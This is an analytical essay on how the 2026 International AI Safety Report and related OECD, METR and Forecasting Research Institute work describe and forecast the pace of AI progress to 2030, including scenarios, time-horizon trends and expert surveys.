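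Bengio and colleagues also write in the introduction that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve". This is compatible with the lack of consensus, because an expert who predicts a sharp slowdown and one who predicts a sharp acceleration both expect improvement. The sentence implies only that most experts do not expect a complete halt. They give no figure or source for "most".

The 2026 Report is more definite about the previous year, saying that developments since January 2025 had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid trajectories in the 2025 Report. It cites as evidence better scientific reasoning, agents that could carry out longer tasks, lower prices and wider use. It also mentions hundreds of billions of dollars of planned spending on data centres and the routine use of AI tools in AI development.

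The gains in reasoning and in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete are the best evidence for this judgement. Spending and wider use are weaker evidence, because spending reflects what companies expect and use can also grow when prices fall. Nobody can check the judgement precisely, because the 2025 Report's section on future capabilities gives no rate of improvement for "slowly", "rapidly" or "extremely rapidly". Still, "slow" would poorly describe a year in which the best scores on several hard tests rose steeply.

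### Why "steady" progress is steep

If AI progress were to "continue at current rates", the growth rate would stay the same, so the gains would become larger every year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl used "steadily" in this sense in their October article, which described AI as advancing "quickly and steadily". Readers may nonetheless take continued progress at current rates as the moderate option, halfway between stagnation and upheaval.

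The length of software task that AI systems can complete shows the effect. At the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems completed tasks of about 30 minutes with an 80% success rate, and the length had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, the length after *t* months would be:

30 minutes × 2^(*t*/7)

This gives about five and a half hours after two years and about 58 hours, or more than seven working days, after four. Bengio and colleagues therefore project that, if the trend continues, AI systems will be able to do several-hour tasks by 2027 or 2028 and several-day tasks by the end of the decade.

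Even a slowdown can bring large changes from the same starting point. If each doubling took 14 months, systems would reach five and a half hours after four years, about eleven times the starting length. If each doubling took three and a half months, they would reach roughly 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. They would stay near 30 minutes only if progress plateaued.

These numbers describe well-defined software tasks, and Bengio and colleagues warn against reading too much into them. The tasks leave out common difficulties of real projects, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people. An 80% success rate is also probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions.

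"Current rates" is also ambiguous because the rate depends on the period measured. The seven-month doubling time describes about six years of progress. The Key Update reports a rise from 18 minutes to two hours, at a 50% success rate, which implies a doubling time of about 4.4 months over the most recent year. Four years of growth would multiply the length of tasks by about 116 at the slower rate and by about 1,900 at the faster one, so two people who both predict that current trends will continue could expect very different systems in 2030.

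The 2026 Report has a similar problem with compute. Bengio and colleagues write in one place that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, and in another that it would grow roughly 3,000-fold by then if the recent trend continued. Fivefold annual growth produces a 125-fold increase after three years and a roughly 3,000-fold increase after five. They do not reconcile the two figures.

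### Does the new wording show a shift in opinion?

Between 2024 and 2026, the wording moved from a prominent prediction of a slowdown to a baseline of continued progress. The ranges cannot show whether expert opinion as a whole changed, because no edition's summary counts how many experts hold each view. Some experts probably did come to expect faster progress, since Bengio's note on o3 records a change in his own expectations.

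Expert opinion could have changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026 while every edition's range remained accurate. For example, a hypothetical group of 100 experts in 2024 might include 50 who are confident of a slowdown, 35 who expect the current pace to continue and 15 who expect something much faster. If the numbers were 10, 60 and 30 by 2026, every edition's range would accurately describe the group in both years. This is because "some experts" can mean 50 people or 10, and a path can be plausible whoever believes in it. The wording could also have changed in the same way if nobody had changed their mind.

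Another possible explanation for the new terms is a change of source material. In the foreword to the 2026 Report, Bengio writes that the team used new work from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers "more specific scenarios and forecasts". A summary that draws on scenarios will naturally refer to what is plausible and will need a date such as 2030. The change of sources could also explain why the summary no longer mentions experts when it gives the range.

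Most of the writers were also new, and new writers may summarise the same debate differently. Only 13 of the 33 people the 2026 Report lists as writers had belonged to the 2025 writing group. Clare and Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 Report. Daniel Privitera had been lead writer and Sören Mindermann scientific lead for the first two editions. Both advised Bengio while the team planned the 2026 Report, and became consultants in July 2025.

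Bengio had the final say over all three editions, and by October 2025 he had said publicly that continued improvement was more likely than a plateau. His view may have influenced the 2026 summary, but the summary does not repeat his forecast. It still lists a plateau as a plausible outcome and does not call it less likely than the others.

To measure a shift in opinion, researchers would have to ask comparable groups of experts the same question in different years. The question would also have to specify a measure of progress and a date. Otherwise, someone who said "rapid" in both 2024 and 2026 might have meant two different speeds.

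### Statements since February 2026

When the 2026 Report came out, Bengio discussed pace mainly in relation to safety. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch, he said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. That could remain true even if AI progress slowed, because it compares two speeds. The interview's introduction goes further than the Report's summary. It describes the Report as an account of "accelerating capabilities", while the summary presents acceleration as one of several plausible outcomes.

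Bengio made a similar comparison in July 2026 as co-chair of a separate body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence about AI is clear, which is essentially the evidence dilemma.

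The panel estimated in its preliminary report that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The seven-month trend in the 2026 Report is at the slow end of that range, and the 4.4 months implied by the Key Update is close to the fast end.

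## The four scenarios for 2030 in the 2026 report

The summary of the 2026 Report gives a range of speeds for AI progress, but officials also need to know what AI could do by 2030 at each speed. For this, Bengio and colleagues adopted the OECD's four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes these scenarios in full, and the 2026 Report contains a shorter version.

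Hobbs and colleagues published their working paper on 3 February 2026, the same day as the 2026 Report. The paper is by OECD staff but does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

### How the OECD built the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts. They also mapped the factors that drive AI progress and extended current trends to 2030. They gave the trends only a supporting role and call one of their assumed growth rates "relatively arbitrary". A larger OECD group of experts on the future of AI then reviewed the scenarios.

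Most of the nine interviewees had also worked on the 2026 Report. They included Bengio and six of the Report's senior advisers, among them Stuart Russell. Jonas Sandbrink worked at the AI Security Institute, which helps run the Report's secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, had no obvious connection to the Report. The Report's lead writers also contributed to the OECD team's discussions. The OECD's judgement that all four scenarios are plausible therefore gives the 2026 Report little independent support.

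The OECD chose the interviewees for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, and lists none as working for an AI company. They were well placed to judge technical obstacles but had no special expertise in whether investors will keep paying for larger models, which every scenario partly depends on.

The team described what AI can do using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a trial set of nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. On these scales, metacognition means monitoring one's own reasoning and knowing what one does not know. Physical manipulation means handling objects, and robotic intelligence means acting independently in natural surroundings, which also requires planning and dealing with people.

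| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030 if progress slows | 2030 if progress continues | 2030 if progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
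| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and because they are whole numbers, they don't show gains of less than one level. If progress slows, for example, creativity and vision still improve, but by less than one level. The starting scores describe AI in late 2024, although the paper treats them as the level of 2025, so they leave out what AI gained in a year when it reached gold-medal standard in mathematics.

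### What happens in each scenario

To compare the scenarios, suppose a hospital wants new software for scheduling operations.

If progress stalls, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they make things up, lose track of long tasks and need detailed instructions. The hospital's programmers could ask AI to write pieces of the software, but they would have to plan the project, supply the background and check the results. This happens if existing methods hit fundamental limits or investment collapses, and nobody finds an innovation as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The OECD compares this plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

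Hobbs and colleagues also give two reasons to find a complete stall less plausible than a slowdown. They think researchers will probably find some useful new algorithms by 2030, and that even disappointing returns from scaling would probably bring small improvements.

If progress slows, AI systems become what the 2026 Report calls "useful assistants". They can answer questions on any expert subject, usually reliably, and complete well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. The hospital could hand them a whole component, such as the page where surgeons book operating theatres, if someone wrote a clear brief and reviewed the important decisions. The systems remember key facts but are poor at learning new skills after release. Robots still work mostly in places such as warehouses and laboratories.

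In this scenario, researchers have already made the easiest improvements to deep learning. Larger models bring smaller gains than developers hoped, and investors cut back. Antibiotic discovery slowed in a similar way after its golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s, once researchers had made the easy finds with existing methods. The cost of scaling makes a slowdown easy to imagine, because each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. But the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, better algorithms could make up for some of the lost investment.

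If progress continues, the gains from 2025 to 2030 are as remarkable as those from 2020 to 2025. AI systems become "expert collaborators" that can do many month-long professional tasks that are entirely digital. The hospital could set a goal and some limits, and the AI would consult the surgeons, build the software and correct its own mistakes. It could learn on the job to some extent by combining a large working memory, a store of key facts and regular retraining. Robots could do some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses.

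Developers could reach this point by training larger models, finding algorithms as valuable as those of the past decade, or both. A similar trend is Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. The OECD's main reason for doubt is that weaknesses in continual learning, metacognition and creativity may persist even if researchers try new methods.

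If progress accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks, and the 2026 Report compares them to "human-level remote workers". They learn new skills as they work and pursue broad goals, which they can revise. Such a system might discover that the hospital's delays come from a shortage of recovery beds and propose a different project. Even in this scenario, robots mostly remain worse than people, though they handle complex tasks in many industries.

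In the acceleration scenario, AI progress speeds up through continued scaling, new breakthroughs and growing help from AI in AI research. A similar case is DNA sequencing, where cost efficiency improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because researchers developed new methods. Hobbs and colleagues also list energy shortages as a bottleneck in AI research that faster programming would not remove.

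The OECD paper also describes two variants of each scenario, in which some abilities advance faster or slower than the others. In one variant of the slow scenario, robots improve more than expected. The variants of the fast scenario are AGI, with a score of 5 on every scale, and superintelligence, with most scores above 5. Bengio and colleagues left the scores and all eight variants out of the 2026 Report.

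### What "plausible" means

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios. They call all four plausible because the evidence is "insufficient to discount" any of them. By this standard, a scenario is plausible unless there is good reason to reject it, so weaker evidence leaves more scenarios plausible.

Hobbs and colleagues set a low standard for plausibility. They describe AGI and superintelligence as "speculative" variants, yet conclude that the capability levels in all their scenarios and variants are plausible by 2030.

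When asked what they expected AI to be able to do in 2030, the experts consulted for the OECD paper described levels that matched slow or continued progress. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, and for some this included a stall or superintelligence. These answers are the closest the OECD paper comes to ranking the scenarios, but the 2026 Report's account of the scenarios omits them. The group was small and had close ties to the Report, so its answers cannot establish what experts in general expect, but including them would have shown readers that these experts did not consider the four scenarios equally likely.

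Scenarios can all be "plausible" in the ordinary sense even if one is ten times as likely as another. The August 2026 version of *Preparing for the Age of AI*, the appliedAI Institute's outlook for European decision-makers, calls three paths for the next 36 months plausible, but gives a plateau a 5% chance, continued progress 50% and accelerated progress 45%. These figures are the institute's own judgement, and its paths do not match the OECD's exactly, so the percentages do not show how likely the OECD's scenarios are.

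A scenario's plausibility can also change quickly. According to the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time by February 2026, whereas the OECD's stall scenario allows for only four-hour tasks in 2030. On that measure, AI had already passed the stall scenario's 2030 level in the month the OECD published it. Progress could still stall at a higher level, but the Government Office for Science has no such scenario. Even in its slowest scenarios, AI is substantially more capable in 2030 than in 2026.

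### A quarter of the probability each?

If a reader sees four plausible scenarios without probabilities and gives each a 25% chance, the result depends on how the scenarios divide up the future rather than on evidence about AI. With the OECD's four scenarios, progress slower than today's gets 50%, because both a stall and a slowdown count towards it. The summary of the 2026 Report merges those two into one outcome, which would lower the figure to 33%. The Government Office for Science has five scenarios, two with slower progress, two with continued progress and one in which AI takes off, so equal shares would give slower progress 40%.

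The OECD's scenarios also do not cover every possibility. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of AI that advances rapidly until 2027 and then plateaus. By 2030, such AI might have the abilities described in the slow scenario, despite its rapid early progress. Unless someone decides where to count mixed cases like this, the probabilities of the four scenarios need not add up to 100%.

Other readers may pick the middle outcome. The four scenarios have no single middle one, but the Report's summary lists three outcomes, and the middle one is progress at current rates. An outcome's position depends on what the Report lists on either side of it, so being in the middle is not evidence that it will happen. The OECD's experts did expect one of the two central scenarios, so a reader who picked the middle by habit might agree with them without knowing their reasons.

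Detailed scenarios can also mislead. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are widely read narratives of rapid progress towards advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, reports sceptics' complaint that a chain of individually plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. If acceleration required continued scaling, a new breakthrough and substantial help from AI in research, and each had an independent 60% chance, the chance of all three would be about 22%. A stall also requires more than one thing to happen, since existing methods must fail and researchers must find no replacement.

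The complaint is weaker against the OECD's scenarios than against a single detailed story, because each scenario is a broad class that AI could reach by several routes. Defenders of detailed scenarios can also fairly reply that, given the details, critics must say which step they reject.

Hobbs and colleagues ask policymakers to consider the whole range of scenarios. For some purposes, governments can do this without probabilities. They can check, for example, whether a planned AI law would still make sense in all four scenarios. Deciding how much to spend preparing for each one is harder without at least a rough ranking by likelihood.

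### A system that fits no single scenario

Suppose that in 2030 the best AI system can complete software projects that take a person a month. However, it cannot learn on the job, and it cannot handle physical tasks. Its features point in different directions:

- The month-long projects point to continued progress. The OECD uses a software engineering project as its example of what AI can do in that scenario, while in the slow scenario AI manages tasks of hours or days.
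- The inability to learn on the job points to a stall or a slowdown. The score for knowledge, learning and memory is 3 in both, and the OECD describes AI in both as poor at acquiring new skills after release.
- The inability to handle physical tasks also points to a stall or a slowdown, with scores of 2 for both physical abilities. Even in those scenarios robots do simple jobs in controlled surroundings, so a system with no physical ability at all would fall below the lowest scenario.

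A system that can carry out a month of programming would be a dramatic change from 2025, and that could outweigh the other two features, which suggest slow progress.

The two most relevant OECD variants, both from the scenario of continued progress, only partly fit the imagined system. "Forgetful AI" has weak memory and learning but keeps the scenario's physical abilities, while "Digital-Only AI" has weak physical abilities but keeps the better memory. The imagined system has both weaknesses, so the best description is probably continued progress with two exceptions.

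Weak memory also lowers Forgetful AI's score for problem solving, and it tends to fail at tasks that require it to retain new information. It might still finish a month-long project if it kept good notes. For example, it could write down in the first week that the client wants prices in euros and look this up in the fourth. But it could not become a better programmer through experience, so it would start its tenth project with no more skill than its first. Whether it could complete a month-long project depends on whether "learning on the job" includes keeping notes, which the OECD treats as a partial substitute for learning.

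Hobbs and colleagues observe that leading systems are excellent at retrieving large amounts of information but largely lack continual learning. The single score of 3 for knowledge, learning and memory covers both abilities, so it doesn't show this distinction.

A single label for progress also hides differences between abilities, and different parts of government care about different abilities. The same system might speed up AI research but be useless for kitchen work. If a cybersecurity agency heard only that progress would slow, it might not prepare for a system able to spend the equivalent of a month looking for weaknesses in a bank's software. A health ministry that heard "progress continues" might expect care-home robots that never arrive.

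The four main scenarios cannot show such combinations well because the OECD assumes that different abilities will keep improving at roughly their present relative rates. Its variants relax that assumption. Bengio and colleagues left out the variants, which made the scenarios simpler to use but removed the part that deals directly with uneven progress, even though they stress elsewhere in the 2026 Report that AI capabilities are "jagged". Their short scenario descriptions mention memory and physical tasks separately, so a careful reader could still notice that the imagined system fits no single scenario.

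### Do the historical analogues explain anything?

Each analogue is a technology that followed the curve in question. The examples are enough to counter claims that rapid progress always stops soon, or that it never does. But one example per curve does not show how often technologies follow that curve, or which of the four curves AI progress most resembles.

Antibiotic discovery comes closest to an explanation because the OECD proposes that both slowdowns happen when researchers use up the easy discoveries. The comparison would be informative if there were evidence that AI researchers have run out of easy discoveries. Hobbs and colleagues say only that they might have, and count the recent success of reasoning models as a sign that new algorithms could still bring large gains.

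Aircraft speed levelled off because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, which made faster aircraft impractical for carrying passengers. Nobody has identified a comparable barrier for AI, and the OECD's stall could result from something different, such as a fall in investment. The economic lesson may be more useful. Concorde later carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound, but the rest of the industry did not follow. AI developers might similarly be able to build better models but find that too few customers will pay for them. Past "winters" in AI research, which Hobbs and colleagues mention briefly among the reasons a stall is plausible, may be a closer comparison because they happened in the same field.

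Moore's law shows that exponential improvement can last for decades, but AI training has depended on rapidly growing budgets as well as better chips. Computing performance per dollar has improved by about 30% a year, while the compute used to train leading models has roughly quadrupled each year. Developers made up the difference by spending more. The cost of compute for training a leading model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, a rate that cannot continue for five decades.

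DNA sequencing illustrates well how new methods can speed up progress, which is part of the OECD's path to acceleration. But it has no equivalent of AI helping to design better AI, which would make acceleration most dramatic. The example is also about the falling cost of doing the same job, whereas the scenario is about AI becoming able to do new ones. AI has already had a comparable fall in cost. Between 2022 and 2024, the price of running a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a test of language understanding fell 280-fold, but this does not show that AI was gaining new abilities at an increasing rate.

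The OECD paper gives an analogue for each scenario, followed by a list of arguments for and against the scenario's plausibility. Bengio and colleagues kept the analogues, such as aircraft and antibiotics, but dropped the lists. They discuss many of the same arguments elsewhere in the section, but a reader who turns straight to the scenarios won't see them.

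## The forecasts the 2026 report quoted

The 2026 Report gives no probabilities for the four scenarios, but it includes several numbers about the future in the same section. It quotes two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, one on AI's progress in mathematics and the other on the chance of a sharp acceleration. It also extends a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The Report attributes the forecasts to the people who made them, introduces the projection with an "if", and never combines the numbers into an estimate of how likely each scenario is.

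### Test scores in mathematics

The mathematics forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute set up in 2025 to collect forecasts precise enough to check later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, was also a senior adviser to the 2026 Report. The institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record of prediction.

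According to Bengio and colleagues, the median expert saw a 50% chance that AI models would score at least 55% by 2027 and at least 75% by 2030 on "undergraduate-level" problems from FrontierMath. GPT-5 had scored about 25% in 2025, so the forecast had the top score doubling in roughly two years and then rising another 20 points in three. The slower rise after 2027 does not necessarily mean slower AI progress, because the last problems on a test are usually the hardest.

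The Report gives only the medians. Some panel members expected much more, and 23% of the experts predicted that models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, meaning that scores would be too high to distinguish good models from better ones.

The panel's record on a similar question suggests that the medians may be too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030. By the time *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them, so the result is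 less surprising than the percentages suggest. Even so, progress that the experts had expected to take five years took almost no time.

In earlier research, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading comprehension test.

### Six years of progress in two

The acceleration figures come from a pilot survey that the institute ran with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They questioned 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (METR, 2025). One of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had done machine learning research. METR warns that these experts do not represent AI experts in general. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by the US government or been highly accurate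 on a public forecasting site.

The forecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of compute used in training and the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

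Because growth in effective compute multiplies from year to year, a threefold acceleration is a very demanding standard. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms contribute another threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Six years of that would bring:

12⁶ ≈ 3 million-fold growth

To fit this into two years, effective compute would have to grow about 1,700-fold each year. Both groups doubted that developers could enlarge their training runs that quickly. They thought a rapid acceleration was most likely in techniques that improve a model after its initial training.

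| Median chance of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Bengio and colleagues quote the 20% and the 8% correctly, then write that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" under the condition about month-long projects, without specifying which forecasters. The 18% is the superforecasters' estimate, up from 8%, while the experts' estimate hardly changed from 20%. A reader could easily conclude that success at month-long research would make both groups expect faster progress.

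METR concludes that evidence about month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups on this question. The groups would then agree that the chance of the acceleration is about one in five. The experts thought it more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

The medians also hide large differences between individuals. METR reports that participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude, and calls some of the combined figures "fragile". With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so replacing one person could move it noticeably. The 2026 Report calls the survey a pilot study but omits the number of participants and how much they disagreed.

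The report also omits the forecasts about consequences. METR and the institute asked about four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not eliminate the difference.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides some direct evidence about acceleration from Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the central estimate as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted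 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

This finding does not settle the pilot's question, because it concerns one company and uses a different measure and baseline. The deadline is also tight, since the two years must begin by the start of 2027. If progress ran at twice the old rate in the first year, it would have to run at four times that rate in the second. Still, a doubling of speed at a leading company so soon after the survey suggests that the superforecasters' 8% estimate was too low.

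### Extending the time-horizon trend

The projection in the 2026 Report uses a measure that METR researchers proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and fitted a curve to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

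Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the AI system's 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply the chance of success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

Bengio and colleagues start from an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. After five years, this gives:

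0.5 hours × 2^(60/7) ≈ 190 hours

That is nearly five 40-hour weeks. For 2030, the Report describes tasks "lasting several days", which is cautious if the trend continues to the end of that year.

The doubling time matters more than the starting point. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early 2026 data revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The table applies both rates to the Report's 30 minutes.

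| Doubling time | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11 times as long, or about 5 hours | 380 times as long, or about 190 hours |
| 3.6 months | 100 times as long, or about 50 hours | 104,000 times as long, or about 52,000 hours |

The last figure is about 26 years of full-time work. It follows from the arithmetic, but nobody has evidence that the measure would still be meaningful at that length, because METR would need tasks whose difficulty it could estimate in decades of work.

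Newer time horizons are not always comparable with the Report's 30 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Horizons also vary with the success rate used. In late 2025, horizons at a 50% success rate were about five times as long as those at 80%. If that ratio held, a system with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have an 80% horizon of about four hours.

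In May 2026, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. The model's measured 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On the Report's trend, AI would not have reached that level until about the middle of 2027. Some of the difference may be due to changes in measurement, because METR had added longer tasks and removed flawed ones earlier in the year.

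*METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute spending. According to Newsroom America, METR still found exponential improvement in some capabilities in November, but that finding does not show whether the rate has changed.

### How far to trust the time horizons

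METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 30-minute horizon could really be 13 or 69 minutes. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possibility that has not been tested.

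Long tasks are a particular problem because METR had few of them and often had to guess how long a person would need. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged this forecast much too conservative by early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Yet the 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than the range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles for December.

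Equal multiples may also represent unequal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason for caution about extending any trend upwards from 30 minutes. It also makes the gains of 2026 more impressive, because AI systems made them in the harder range.

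The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison is imperfect, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But the three-hour horizon METR measured in May is still about 15 times as long as OpenAI's, so extrapolation alone cannot explain the gap.

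METR's own results are consistent with this. Newsroom America describes an exercise in which models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an answer that a computer can check. Sayash Kapoor, one of the 2026 Report's writers, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

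### Where the numbers fall among the scenarios

None of these numbers can be converted into a probability for one of the OECD's scenarios, but some fit certain scenarios better than others.

In the median forecasts, FrontierMath scores triple between 2025 and 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a stall. The forecasts are compatible with the other three scenarios, which differ mainly in how long AI can work alone and whether it can learn on the job.

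On the Report's seven-month trend, AI would complete tasks of about a month by the end of 2030, which matches the scenario in which progress continues. In the institute's April and May 2026 survey of its panel, the median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The trend reaches that length in spring 2028, so the median expert expected slower progress than the Report projected. Eight-hour tasks in 2030 would fit the scenario in which progress slows. The median superforecaster chose 2028, in line with the trend, and the median member of the public chose 2037.

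Experts and superforecasters were both too cautious about near-term progress. Experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. Mythos came close to both figures before the survey closed.

The pilot survey's 20% is the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. It is not the probability of the OECD's acceleration scenario, which sets a level for AI to reach by 2030 but no rate of progress. AI could reach human level by 2030 without progress tripling in speed, or could fall short even if it did. The remaining 80% covers everything from a complete stall to progress at twice the old rate.

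### What the expert panel expects

The panel's forecasts for AGI give a better idea of how likely its members think the acceleration scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

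The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. If it did happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median year of 2047.

The forecast dates assume that AGI will arrive at some point. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that, if so, it arrives by 2050 gives an overall chance of only 40%. The overall chance by 2039 is about 20%, and the chance by 2030 must be lower still. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's own uncertainty and does not include disagreement between experts.

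The panel also considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Each expert predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose it, but the institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. Readers objected that the experts had not estimated a probability, among them titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute then corrected its wording, according to a note under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

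Two experts could give that answer for different reasons. One might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel would call it rapid. The other might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. A commenter on titotal's post added that even the survey's baseline scenario was very optimistic about AI, so people who expected less had no suitable option. The 23% is therefore poor evidence about the OECD's scenarios, even though the survey's scenarios have similar names.

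### Did expert opinion converge?

In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first survey, held in summer 2025. Panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The table gives the average scores of panelists who answered both times.

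| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

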